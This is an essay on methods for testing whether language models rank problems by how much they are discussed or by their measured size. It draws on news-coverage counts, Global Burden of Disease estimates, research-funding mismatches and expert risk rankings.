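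Our World in Data also cites Isch (2025), which found that changes in death rates account for only a tiny fraction of changes in newspaper coverage. This is useful for testing language models because the amount of discussion often changes while an issue's magnitude stays the same.

The size of the gap depends on how articles are counted. *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (Acisu, 2025) combines synonyms in each search, so an article on high blood pressure counts toward heart disease. The stroke search excludes articles that mention golf. An article must also contain related keywords more than once, which removes passing mentions and often cuts the count by half or more. This rule removed many obituaries from the counts for stroke, cancer and Alzheimer's disease. The COVID-19 count fell by the largest proportion, because articles on schools or the economy often mention the pandemic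 only once.

Whether to count passing mentions of an issue depends on what the tester is measuring. They add little to public discussion, but they are part of the training text, so a count of the model's exposure to the issue should normally include them. A tester can count with and without them and see whether the results differ.

Mismatched definitions can produce much larger errors. Terrorism's share of *New York Times* coverage was more than 18,000 times its share of deaths, but the death figure includes only the 16 terrorism deaths in the United States that year, while the coverage figure also includes articles on terrorism in foreign conflicts. If both figures covered the same territory, terrorism would probably still be heavily over-represented, though by a smaller factor. The first version of the article also counted drug overdoses twice, once under their own heading and once as accidents.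 Correcting this reduced accidents' share of deaths from 9.5% to 7.8%.

A typo in a search query can also change the count. The published query for heart disease has "hease" where "disease" seems to belong. If the researchers ran it that way, they would have missed some articles that repeat "heart disease" but use none of the other paired terms. The typo cannot explain the main result, because Acisu found broadly the same pattern when counting single mentions. A separate check on more than 200 American news sources gave similar shares, with somewhat more coverage of cancer and COVID-19.

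A hypothetical count for stroke shows how to correct for such errors. Suppose a search for "stroke", "brain hemorrhage" and related terms returns 40,000 documents. The tester reads a random 200 and finds that 120 concern the illness, while the rest concern other topics such as swimming or luck, so an estimated 24,000 of the documents are relevant. The tester then takes 100 documents already known to be about stroke, chosen without using the search terms, and finds that the search returns 80 of them. Dividing 24,000 by 0.8 gives an estimated 30,000 relevant documents in total. The uncorrected count was a third too high, or about 0.4 of a doubling, which is small compared with differences such as the 224-fold gap in conflict coverage.

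Diffuse issues are harder to measure. *Shifting Narratives* (2025) uses GDELT to study, state by state, how American coverage of homelessness relates to attitudes on X, and acknowledges that people in one state can read another state's news online. Deciding what counts as coverage of homelessness is even harder. Suppose, again with invented figures, that "homelessness" appears in 10,000 documents. Adding "homeless", "unhoused" and "rough sleeper" brings the total to 50,000, but many of these are crime reports that describe a suspect as homeless. Adding "eviction" and "housing insecurity" brings it to 130,000, but many of these are about rent.

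How much people discuss an issue depends on which topics count as part of it, and no sample of documents can settle that. On the narrowest count, people discuss homelessness less than stroke, and on the broadest they discuss it more than four times as much. The tester should choose a boundary before seeing the model's ranking and apply it to the discussion count, the measure of magnitude and the question put to the model. If the count includes articles on eviction, the measure of magnitude should include people at risk of eviction, and the question should define the problem in the same way. Repeating the analysis with both the narrow and broad counts is also worthwhile, because a conclusion that holds for only one of them is weak.

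The way a list divides issues can also create a false pattern. "Cancer" as a single entry has a high death toll and a large amount of coverage, but if the tester splits it into twenty tumour types, each has much less of both. If the tester splits every illness this way but keeps all violence under one heading, violence may have both the highest toll and the most coverage, which would make discussion seem to match magnitude better than it does.

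### Comparisons with the news agenda

Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models before major elections*, come closest to comparing a model's issue priorities with the news. In the week before the 2024 American presidential election, they asked ChatGPT (GPT-4o without web access) and Microsoft Copilot questions such as "What issues should I care the most about during american elections?" and recorded which of 15 issues each answer mentioned. For comparison, they extracted issues from the headlines and web addresses of election stories in 20 leading newspapers over the two months before the vote, and took voters' priorities from two surveys.

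ChatGPT mentioned issues roughly in proportion to the importance voters gave them, and its mentions matched news coverage less closely. Compared with the news, it gave less space to issues that mattered somewhat more to Republicans or much more to Democrats, and more space to issues that mattered about equally to both parties' voters. This seems to suggest that ChatGPT repeats voters' opinions more than it follows the amount of news coverage. But asking about election issues is close to asking what voters care about, so an answer that matches the surveys may simply be correct.

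The design also has little power to test the effect of discussion. Damião and colleagues collected only 77 American answers from the two chatbots together. They counted an issue once per answer, so an issue listed first counted the same as one listed last. They also combined the 15 issues into five groups by party preference, which can hide large mismatches on single issues. They had no measure of how serious each issue was.

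Geiß, of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, found a closer match with the news during Norway's 2025 election campaign. When users asked conventional questions, AI chatbots emphasised issues very similar to those in search results and on news sites. When users added personal details such as their occupation or ideology, the chatbots emphasised different issues. Similarity to the news may not come from training, because a chatbot that searches the web can take its emphasis from that day's articles. Tests of the effect of exposure in training should therefore be run with web search off.

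Neither study asked a model to rank issues by importance and then compared the ranking with both news coverage and an independent measure of magnitude. Funkhouser made this comparison for the American public in 1973, but no published study appears to have made it for a language model.

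## Measuring magnitude in health: the Global Burden of Disease

Checking a model's ranking against the real size of the issues requires measuring them all in the same unit. Funkhouser could not do this in 1973, because no single statistic covers both campus unrest and the Vietnam War. It is possible in health, where the Global Burden of Disease (GBD) study estimates how much healthy life people lose to each disease and injury, measured in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle coordinates the study. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (Hay, Ong et al., 2025) reports estimates from the latest round, GBD 2023, for 204 countries and territories from 1990 to 2023.

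The GBD's causes don't overlap, and together they cover all disease and injury, so each death counts once. They come at four levels of detail. Heart attacks, for example, are counted under ischaemic heart disease, which is part of cardiovascular diseases, within the broader group of non-communicable diseases. The estimates have uncertainty intervals, and the data are public. Few other fields offer anything similar, so a result about diseases may not hold for issues such as corruption, where people disagree about what to measure.

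### How deaths and illness become DALYs

A DALY total adds the years that people lose by dying early to the healthy time they lose while living with illness:

> DALYs = years of life lost (YLLs) + years lived with disability (YLDs)

The YLLs for a death are the further years someone of that age could have expected to live. Each condition has a *disability weight* from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as death). A condition's YLDs for a year are the number of people who have it multiplied by its weight.

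Suppose disease A kills 1,000 people in a year who could each have expected to live 30 more years (30,000 YLLs), and another 200,000 people live with it at a disability weight of 0.2 (40,000 YLDs). Its total is 70,000 DALYs. Disease B kills 2,000 people who could each have expected to live 8 more years (16,000 YLLs), and another 50,000 people live with it at a weight of 0.1 (5,000 YLDs), for a total of 21,000 DALYs. Disease A has more than three times the burden of disease B even though it kills half as many people.

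One problem with the data used in the GBD study is that many death records carry "garbage codes", which are no use as a cause of death (Nomura, Yoneoka and colleagues, 2020, *Limited alignment of publicly competitive disease funding with disease burden in Japan*). The study uses statistical models to share those deaths out among usable causes.

People lost about 2.80 billion disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) worldwide in 2023. Non-communicable diseases accounted for 1.80 billion of them, and infectious, maternal, neonatal and nutritional conditions for 681 million. According to *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries*, the largest non-communicable causes were ischaemic heart disease (193 million), stroke (157 million) and diabetes (90.2 million).

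The order of causes depends on the year, the place and whether the ranking adjusts for age. *Unequal disease burdens*, which uses 2021 data, ranks neonatal disorders first in the world, ahead of COVID-19 and ischaemic heart disease, and stroke first in China. Its ranking is age-standardised, meaning it shows the burden in a population with a fixed mix of ages, and the order can change with the mix researchers choose. COVID-19, second in that ranking, had fallen to 20th among the world's causes of death by 2023. If a model still ranks it near the top, the reason may be the amount of news coverage in 2020 or training data with figures that were correct but are now out of date.

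The choice of measure matters at least as much. In *Burden of disease and economic evaluation of healthcare interventions*, Catalá-López, García-Altés and colleagues (2011) calculated the 2006 burden of 20 disease categories in Spain in four ways. They also counted the 477 economic evaluations of treatments and prevention published there between 1983 and 2008. The table shows six of the categories as percentages of each total.

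| Category | Deaths | YLLs | YLDs | DALYs | Economic evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular diseases | 33.6 | 24.4 | 4.6 | 12.9 | 15.7 |
| Cancers | 27.2 | 33.9 | 2.7 | 15.9 | 13.2 |
| Neuropsychiatric conditions | 7.7 | 5.2 | 46.8 | 29.2 | 9.6 |
| Accidents and injuries | 4.3 | 11.4 | 2.9 | 6.5 | 0.6 |
| Sense organ diseases | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 8.1 | 2.5 |
| Infectious and parasitic diseases | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 15.3 |

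Cardiovascular diseases cause the most deaths, cancers the most years of life lost (YLLs), and neuropsychiatric conditions the most disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). Whether a model is right to rank heart disease above depression therefore depends on the measure.

### Research compared with burden

The research literature is also a good record of one kind of discussion about disease. *Global distribution of research efforts* (Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues, 2025) compared each disease group's share of research papers with its share of the world's DALYs from 1999 to 2021. PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, labels each paper with standard subject terms. The researchers had GPT-4o judge whether each of 5,032 disease terms matched each of 180 GBD causes, then grouped the causes into 16 broad categories. Measured against two cardiologists' manual matches for the heart-disease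 terms, the model's matches classified 94.9% of articles correctly, compared with 67.0% for the usual method based on medical billing codes.

The final dataset contains 8.6 million links between papers and causes, drawn from 6.7 million papers. A paper on both diabetes and stroke counts as two links.

Cancers, neurological disorders and digestive diseases accounted for a larger share of research than of disease burden. The reverse was true for cardiovascular diseases, maternal and neonatal disorders, and respiratory infections, while diabetes and kidney diseases were close to proportionate. The diseases with excess research tended to affect mainly North America, Europe and Oceania, where much of the research is done.

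Schmallenbach's team measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which multiplies each disease group's share of DALYs by the logarithm of that share divided by its share of research, and adds up the results. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. In 2019, respiratory infections and tuberculosis had about 8% of DALYs and 3% of research, which contributes 0.08 × ln(8/3), or about 0.08. The total fell by about half between 1999 and 2019, almost entirely because the disease burden changed. When the researchers held research at its 1999 shares and let only the burden change, they got almost exactly the observed decline, and when they held the burden fixed instead, the decline disappeared.

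Infectious diseases shrank and cardiovascular disease grew over those two decades, while the literature kept nearly the same proportions. This difference can be used to test whether a model follows the literature. If it does, it should rank cardiovascular disease too low and miss much of the change when asked to rank the causes for 1999 and for 2019.

### Finding discordant pairs

Two disease groups form a discordant pair when research funding and disease burden rank them in opposite orders. This doesn't always happen when one group has too much research for its burden and the other too little. Nomura's team compared Japan's competitive research funding for 2015 and 2016 with its DALYs. Cancers received 28.5% of the funding the team could assign to a disease and caused 19.2% of DALYs, while cardiovascular diseases received 8.0% and caused 14.8%. Cancers ranked higher on both measures, so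 a model that puts them first could be following either. Digestive diseases (7.7% of funding, 3.1% of DALYs) and musculoskeletal disorders (1.0% and 11.9%) are more useful because they are a discordant pair. Funding is only a rough guide to discussion, and the team could not assign half of it to any disease.

In the Spanish data, burden in DALYs and the number of economic evaluations had a rank correlation of 0.634 across the 20 categories. Despite this fairly high correlation, the category with more evaluations had the smaller burden in 46 of the 190 possible pairs, by a count from the published table. Many of these 46 are near-ties. Only 17 differ by at least a factor of two in both burden and evaluations, and in only nine of those is the order by burden the same for deaths, YLLs, YLDs and DALYs.

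Accidents and injuries appear in seven of the nine pairs. Researchers published only three economic evaluations on them, compared with 26 on diabetes, although injuries caused over three times as many DALYs. A model that overrated injuries for an unrelated reason would therefore pass most of this test. A tester should spread the pairs over many causes and not count pairs that share a cause as fully independent.

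Pairs chosen from the research literature will also differ from pairs chosen from the news, where cancer gets less than its share of coverage. In the Schmallenbach data, GPT-4o linked the papers to diseases. If it recognised famous diseases more reliably than others, the data would overstate research on famous diseases, and a test of GPT-4o would then partly compare the model with itself. A large error of this kind is unlikely, because the team found little variation between disease groups in a separate check against disease-specific journals.

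### A model's disease scores and the experts'

The largest set of disease judgments from a language model comes from Every Cure, a non-profit that looks for new uses for existing drugs. In *Quantify unmet medical need across the disease landscape*, Sharp, Fragola and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o score 22,701 diseases on 11 criteria, at a total cost of about $120. The prompt gave a disease name and described five levels, and the model had to return only a number from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning greater unmet need.

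For comparison with the model's scores, three of the researchers chose 40 diseases covering a wide range, and two of them scored the diseases separately. The two agreed exactly on 326 of 440 scores, differed by one point on 90 and differed by two on 24. The third helped settle the larger differences. The table gives the rank correlation between the model's scores and the experts', and each criterion's weight in the combined score.

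| Criterion | Weight | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year mortality | 1 | 0.845 | 0.724 to 0.925 |
| Quality-adjusted life years lost | 0.75 | 0.822 | 0.693 to 0.902 |
| Route of administration | 0.5 | 0.737 | 0.547 to 0.870 |
| Side effects of treatment | 0.75 | 0.674 | 0.450 to 0.828 |
| How common the disease is | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.421 to 0.816 |
| Cost to patients | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.411 to 0.821 |
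| Duration | 0.5 | 0.440 | 0.107 to 0.712 |
| Reliability of supply | 0.25 | 0.231 | −0.126 to 0.570 |
| Frequency of administration | 0.25 | 0.045 | −0.371 to 0.403 |
| Whether treatment changes the disease's course | 1 | 0.037 | −0.296 to 0.360 |
| Regulatory barriers | 0.25 | −0.084 | −0.389 to 0.223 |

The model ranked diseases by how lethal and disabling they are much as the experts did, but it rated them as more severe. Among the 30 diseases used to develop the prompts, its ratings were higher than the experts' by about 0.8 of a point for quality-adjusted life years (years of life scaled down for poor health) and 0.6 for mortality.

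Four criteria, which carry 30% of the total weight, show very little or almost no agreement. One of them, whether treatment changes the disease's course, is tied for the highest weight. In the results from Sharp's team, two criteria, frequency of administration and reliability of supply, combined a low correlation with a significant difference in level, although the team write that none did.

The good correlations also need some discounting, because the researchers rewrote each prompt about seven times to bring the scores for those 30 diseases closer to the experts', sometimes adding guidance that corrected earlier errors. The correlations cover all 40 diseases, and the paper gives no separate figure for the ten they held back.

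More importantly, the two strongest results concern how bad a disease is for someone who has it. By that standard, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a rare and usually fatal nerve disease, belongs near the top for mortality, although it kills far fewer people than stroke. The correlation was 0.653 for how common a disease is, the criterion closest to its scale.

### What the agreement leaves open

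Even if the benchmarks were perfect, a correlation of 0.845 would not show whether discussion influences the scores. In the 1978 experiments, people's estimates followed the actual death tolls closely, yet newspaper coverage helped explain their errors. The correlation leaves 29% of the variance in the model's ranking unexplained by the experts' ranking. If the model overrates heavily discussed diseases, the evidence will be in that 29%.

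The experts also worked from the medical literature, including PubMed articles, clinical guidelines and disease databases, and GPT-4o has probably read much of the same material. Sharp and colleagues acknowledge a risk of "epistemic circularity", because biomedical text reflects existing health priorities. Both the experts and the model could then share an error about a disease that researchers have neglected. (Expert rankings outside health raise the same difficulty in a stronger form.)

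The scores are public, so another team could test directly for the effect of discussion. It would start with the scores for how common each disease is, because disease registries provide independent figures for many conditions. The team would remove entries that are groups of diseases, convert the registry figures to the same five-point scale, and count the papers on each disease under all its names. It would then compare the public scores of diseases that have the same registry score but different numbers of papers.

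Suppose that, among diseases that should score 2, the model gives an average score of 2.1 to those with fewer than 100 papers and 2.9 to those with more than 10,000. The diseases are about equally common, so the difference of 0.8 must come from something correlated with the number of papers. It could be severity, since researchers write more about lethal diseases, so the team should also match the diseases on mortality. If the difference remains, discussion is the most likely explanation.

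The comparison has to cover several registry scores, because a model with little information about obscure diseases may score them near the middle of the scale. Its scores for these diseases would be too high when the registry score is 2 and too low when it is 4. A bias toward much-discussed diseases would instead raise the scores of well-known ones at both levels. The ends of the scale are less informative, since the model cannot score above 5 or below 1.

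Sharp's team noticed an error that could hide a real effect of discussion. Given "epilepsy-microcephaly-skeletal dysplasia syndrome", a very rare condition, the model tended to return the values for epilepsy. A familiar name seems to have displaced an unfamiliar one, which may be an effect of exposure. But the error overstates how common a little-discussed disease is, so in the reanalysis it would count against an effect of discussion. Names that contain a better-known disease therefore need a separate analysis. Errors in the registry figures can also distort the result, and correcting for them is another statistical problem.

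This reanalysis would still cover only one older model's judgments of a single attribute. The team could repeat it with a current model at little cost, and also ask the model which diseases matter most.

### Whether models know how common diseases are

A model may misjudge an issue's importance because its figures for the issue's magnitude are wrong, or because it doesn't use the correct figures it can produce. To tell which, a tester must first check whether the model can give accurate figures. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested only this ability in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Responses by Large Language Models*. In late 2023, they put 21 questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard about how many Americans have, or newly develop, two common diseases (hypertension and diabetes) and two rare ones (ALS and cancer of the larynx). They asked each question twice, on different days, and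 accepted answers within 10% of the figure in a reliable source.

| Model | All answers correct | Common diseases | Rare diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.2% | 81.8% | 70.0% |
| Bard | 50.0% | 63.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.2% | 72.7% | 15.0% |

The gap between common and rare diseases was statistically significant only for GPT-3.5, which left 38.1% of all questions unanswered. GPT-4's smaller gap might mean that better models lose less accuracy on rare diseases, but four diseases are too few to establish this. When the researchers gave GPT-4 documents containing the right figures, its accuracy rose to 89.5%, so it sometimes failed even when it had the correct information.

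Common diseases are usually discussed more, so these results cannot separate the effect of how common a disease is from the effect of how much it is discussed. They also show only whether an answer was wrong, not whether it was too high or too low, which a test for distorted magnitudes needs. A better test would use pairs of equally common diseases with very different amounts of literature, and report each error as the ratio of the estimate to the true number. If a disease has 20,000 patients, an estimate of 40,000 is twice the true number and an estimate of 10,000 is half of it. If the ratio is consistently higher for the more discussed disease in each pair, the model's knowledge is distorted.

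### Pitfalls in using burden estimates

GBD figures are almost certainly in models' training data, because they appear in journals, news reports and reference works. A model can therefore appear to judge by magnitude when it is repeating a published ranking, but rank issues by how much they are discussed when no such ranking exists. Testers can ask questions that few pages answer directly, such as which of two causes accounts for more lost healthy years among people aged 20 to 40 in one region. They can also use estimates published after the model's training data ended, for causes whose rank has changed. If the developer has published the training text, testers can search it for the GBD tables. Each GBD round revises the estimates for earlier years, so an answer that disagrees with the latest estimate may match an older one in the training data.

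Results also depend on how diseases are grouped. In Spain, the correlation between disease burden and the number of economic evaluations fell from 0.634 across 20 broad categories to 0.267 across 51 narrower ones. Part of that fall may be due to chance, since several of the narrower categories had only one evaluation. Testers should choose one level of the GBD hierarchy in advance and repeat the analysis at another. Schmallenbach's team repeated its analysis with more detailed categories and reached the same main conclusions.

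DALYs also contain value judgments. *Interpreting the Morbidity Gap* (Morton, 2026) reviews health economists' objections. The original DALY weighted years differently by age and discounted future years, but the GBD dropped both practices in 2010. Critics still dispute what the disability weights mean. Airoldi and Morton (2009) also showed that saving a life can increase the measured burden.

Suppose a woman could expect 7 more years of life at 85 and 6.5 at 86. If she dies at 85, the burden is 7 years. If treatment keeps her alive until 86 in a state with a disability weight of 0.6, the burden is 6.5 + 0.6 = 7.1 years. The total burden has risen even though she gained a year of life, albeit in poor health.

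A tester cannot remove these judgments but can keep a conclusion from depending on them. The question should name its measure ("which causes more deaths?"), and the main test should use pairs that have the same order by deaths, YLLs, YLDs and DALYs. In the Spanish data, injuries exceed diabetes on all four. Sense organ diseases exceed infectious diseases in DALYs but cause practically no deaths, so that pair is a poor choice. A model that ranks infectious diseases higher may be giving more weight to deaths.

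The estimates are weakest where few people record deaths or study a disease, and such diseases tend to get little discussion too. If the GBD underestimates the burden of a neglected infection, a model that ranks it low will seem to track magnitude, when it may rank it low because little is written about it. One safeguard is to compare only pairs of diseases whose uncertainty intervals don't overlap. Ischaemic heart disease (176 to 209 million DALYs in 2023) and stroke (141 to 172 million) just meet this standard. Another is to draw many random values from the intervals, as Schmallenbach's team did for their divergence measure, and see how often the conclusion changes. Neither method helps if the true value lies outside the interval. Repeating the test with estimates for countries that have good death records can check for this, but it leaves out many of the diseases that matter most for the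 question.

Burden also does not measure how much good further effort would do. Catalá-López and colleagues suggest that Spain had so many economic evaluations of infectious diseases partly because effective vaccines and antibiotics existed to evaluate. It can therefore be sensible to devote a large share of research to a disease with a smaller burden, and a model's recommendation to fund work on it may be justified. The right benchmark for deciding where to spend money is the health gained per extra dollar, which researchers have estimated for far fewer diseases than burden.

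Every Cure's combined score gives multiple system atrophy 23.25 and Parkinson's disease 18.50, although Parkinson's is much more common. Multiple system atrophy scores higher because its patients have only drugs that ease symptoms, while Parkinson's patients have several approved treatments. Prevalence makes up only 4% of the score's weight. The score was designed to find diseases that lack good treatments, so someone who compared it with DALYs would mistake this ranking for an error about size.

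## Using expert rankings of causes, and why agreement can be circular

Health researchers can measure stroke and malaria in the same unit, but no such unit covers pandemics, war and poverty. The size of a future pandemic depends on its probability as well as its death toll. War destroys homes and institutions as well as lives, and poverty harms many people without killing them. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) defines a global risk as a possible event or condition that would harm a significant proportion of the world's GDP, population or natural resources, but the definition does not specify how much lost forest is equivalent to a lost life. Without a common unit, a tester can check a model's ranking of such problems against a ranking by experts.

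Expert rankings are judgments about magnitude rather than measurements of it, because the experts still have to convert one kind of harm into another, and their choices can decide the order. *Save 4.2 Million Lives and Generate $1.1 Trillion in Economic Benefits* (Lomborg, 2023) describes how economists working with the Copenhagen Consensus Center, a think tank, compared policies for poorer countries. They valued a year of life at $2,893 for 2020 and discounted future benefits at 8% a year. At that rate, a benefit of $100 fifty years from now counts as about $2 today, whereas at 2% it would count as $37. Preventing a distant catastrophe is therefore worth far less at the higher rate.

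### How four organisations set priorities

The Copenhagen Consensus began by asking how best to spend $50 billion. Its economists ranked specific projects by the ratio of benefits to costs, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Giving Aid Effectively*. For the latest global edition, in 2023, they looked for policies that would return more than $15 for each dollar spent in low- and lower-middle-income countries, and selected twelve. Lomborg lists the twelve in no particular order. Sorted by ratio, e-procurement (moving government purchasing online) comes first at 125, followed by childhood immunisation at 101 and increased trade at 95, with nutrition last at 18.

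These ratios measure what a policy returns per dollar, which is a poor guide to the size of the problem it addresses. The tuberculosis programme returns $46 per dollar, far less than e-procurement. But it would cost $6.2 billion a year, against $76 million for e-procurement, so its total benefit is about thirty times as large.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours uses scale, neglectedness and tractability to judge where one more person could do the most good. The top three problems on its current list are, in order, AI systems that gain power while pursuing goals at odds with human values, people who use AI to seize power, and catastrophic pandemics. War between great powers, factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health and climate change rank lower. *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) explains that 80,000 Hours added AI-enabled power grabs that year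 and made nuclear weapons part of the entry on great power conflict. The staff say they are "pretty sure" that the order is wrong in some ways, and that global health might come first for someone who rejected their views on advanced AI, extreme risks, future generations and the moral standing of animals.

For its 2026 risk report, the World Economic Forum surveyed leaders and experts from business, government, universities and civil society, using 1,302 responses from August and September 2025. Respondents rated the severity of 33 preset risks from 1 to 7, once for the next two years and once for the next ten, and the Forum ranked the risks by simple average. A response could count even if the person spent only two minutes on the survey. Geoeconomic confrontation, meaning the use of tariffs, sanctions and similar tools as weapons, came first over two years, ahead of misinformation and societal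 polarisation. Extreme weather, biodiversity loss and critical change to Earth systems led the ten-year ranking.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked experts for the probability of a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. Assuming AI capabilities advance rapidly by 2030, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 10%, and the chance of one from any cause at 15%. Assuming slow progress, the median for AI was 2%. The institute also calculated the share of total catastrophic risk that each expert attributed to AI, and the median was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress.

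That last calculation is useful for comparing rankings. In the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, people who gave high probabilities for AI catastrophes also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 10% out of a total of 15% and someone who puts it at 1% out of 1.5% differ tenfold on the size of the risk, but both attribute two-thirds of the total to AI. A test of relative importance should compare these shares.

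### Where the lists contradict each other

The table shows where three of the organisations place some of the same issues.

| Issue | Copenhagen Consensus, 2023 | 80,000 Hours | World Economic Forum, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | No policy selected | First and second | 30th over two years, 5th over ten |
| Infectious disease | Policies on immunisation, tuberculosis and malaria | Pandemics third | 27th over two years |
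| War | No policy selected | Below AI and pandemics | 5th over two years, outside the top ten over ten |
| Climate and extreme weather | No policy selected | Last on the main list | Extreme weather 4th over two years, 1st over ten |

Almost any plausible ranking of causes will match some expert ranking. A model that ranks AI first and climate change last agrees with 80,000 Hours and contradicts the World Economic Forum, and the reverse is true of a model that ranks extreme weather first.

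The rankings disagree partly because they measure different things. 80,000 Hours ranks a problem lower if many people already work on it, while the Forum's severity ratings don't take this into account. The Copenhagen Consensus includes only policies that clear its threshold in poorer countries, so it can leave out an enormous issue. In 2015, for example, its economists estimated that wider mobile phone coverage would return $17 per dollar, but they left it out in 2023 because most countries had much better coverage by then.

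Experts also disagree when they answer nearly the same question. *Expert Forecasts of Nuclear Risk* reports that nuclear specialists put the risk of a nuclear catastrophe at 5%, while superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, put it at 1%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause human extinction by 2100. A reader commenting under Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* contrasts this with the guesses of the philosopher Toby Ord, who rated engineered pandemics about thirty times as dangerous as nuclear war. Ord was estimating existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction, but that difference alone seems unlikely to explain so large a reversal.

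### How agreement can be circular

A model may agree with an expert list only because the list was in its training data. 80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI and catastrophic pandemics as top issues since 2016, and the World Economic Forum's Global Risks Report is in its 21st edition. Models have probably been trained on both lists and on articles that repeat them. Published disease-burden figures have the same problem, but a model still has to put those figures in order, while an expert list already gives the order.

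The experts may also be following public attention. Geoeconomic confrontation rose eight places in the World Economic Forum's two-year risk ranking after what the Forum calls a year of heightened uncertainty over trade policy, but the same respondents ranked it only 19th over ten years. Headlines may have driven the rise, though trade conflict may also have become more dangerous. A real change in danger is a less convincing explanation for the environmental ratings. The Forum reports that the two-year severity scores for all environmental risks fell in absolute terms from the previous edition, and it is hard to see why extreme weather, pollution and biodiversity loss would all become less severe within a year. A change in who answered could have contributed, but a shift of attention toward trade and war is at least as plausible. If a model and the Forum's respondents both follow the news,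 their rankings will match even though neither is tracking magnitude.

80,000 Hours deliberately ranks neglected problems higher. Its staff say that if working on one of their chosen problems were common sense, the problem would already get more attention and they would have to rank it lower. They estimate that preventing engineered pandemics receives $1–2 billion a year, about 1/500th of what climate change receives. So a model that followed general news coverage would not reproduce 80,000 Hours' list. But a model can also learn the views of a small community that writes a great deal, and these neglected problems are among the most discussed in that community's forums and essays. A tester's measure of how much a problem is discussed therefore depends on whose writing is counted.

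The remaining circularity comes from the tester's choice of experts. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, quotes 80,000 Hours as saying that it tests its central positions by "regularly surveying domain experts and generalist advisors who share our values". That is reasonable for an adviser that openly starts from those values, but it makes the resulting list a poor neutral standard, because people who did not share them had less chance to influence it.

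The 2022 tournament had a milder version of the problem. According to Hadshar, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters took part. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage from the full study quoted under the Forecasting Research Institute announcement. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. A tester who believes that models underrate AI risk could use the experts as the standard, while one who suspects that models reflect too much excitement about AI could use the Copenhagen list, which includes no AI policy. Either tester could then report that a model had failed to match the experts.

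### What a 6% difference proves

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, compared a model's risk estimates with those of human experts. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts considered how AI would change ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses by estimating the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage a successful attack does. They gave separate estimates for AI systems of increasing ability, discussed their reasons in an online workshop, and then estimated again.

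The researchers put the same questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, now well behind the frontier, with prompts that described five different cybersecurity experts. The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower than the humans'. The humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the model's.

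The close match on probabilities is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because Murray's team gave both the experts and the model a baseline, the value of each factor when AI gives attackers no meaningful help. Suppose a step succeeds 60% of the time without AI, the experts think AI raises this to 70%, and the model thinks AI raises it to 66%. The model's answer is within 6% of the experts' answer. But the question was how much difference AI makes, and the model's increase of 6 points is 40% smaller than the experts' 10. A probability also cannot exceed 1, which limits how far apart two estimates can be.

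The quantities had no such upper limit, and errors in them multiply. If a model's estimates for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per attack are each half the experts' figures, its total is one eighth of theirs, even if its estimate of the chance of success matches theirs exactly. So the model agreed with the experts least on the numbers that determine how large the problem is, and most on bounded numbers close to figures it already had.

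Nobody knows whether the experts or the model was right, because the estimates concern future attacks with hypothetical AI systems. The model's lower totals may be better than the experts', but there are reasons not to treat either as a standard. One expert, who apparently ignored the baseline, gave a value three times lower. The model sometimes predicted that a more capable AI system would help attackers less than a weaker one, although, according to the prompt, the more capable system could do everything the weaker one could. The experts and the model may also have learned from the same security reports. In addition, the study dealt with the size of one threat, not with whether cybercrime matters more than, say, pandemics.

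### Testing the remedies

Lists published after a model's training help test whether it is copying expert rankings. If a model's training text ended in 2025 and it has no web access during the test, it cannot have copied the World Economic Forum's 2026 ranking, published on 14 January 2026. But its training text may include the 2025 edition, and much of the order stayed the same, with extreme weather and biodiversity loss leading the ten-year ranking in both. As with disease-burden estimates, the informative cases are the pairs that changed places. The changes the Forum reports imply that critical change to Earth systems fell from 17th to 24th in the two-year ranking, while economic downturn rose from 19th to 11th. A model that repeats the old list should choose Earth systems as the more severe risk. If it chooses economic downturn, it isn't repeating that list, but it may have absorbed the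 same economic news as the Forum's respondents, so using a later list doesn't remove the effect of shared attention.

A tester can put new questions to experts and keep the answers off the web until the model has responded, so the model cannot copy them even if its training text is recent. The experts may still repeat well-known lists, so the tester should also ask for figures and reasons. The tester could also still pick favourable respondents. To guard against this, the tester should publish the selection rule before collecting answers and recruit at least two groups that are likely to disagree, as the Forecasting Research Institute does with experts and superforecasters.

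Such surveys take a lot of the experts' time. For the single ransomware scenario, each of Murray's experts had to provide 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, in a process that takes weeks or months. The answer format can also change the results. In a survey of the public connected with the 2022 tournament, people who answered in odds put extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Unless the model and the experts answer in the same format, a difference between them may come from the format alone.

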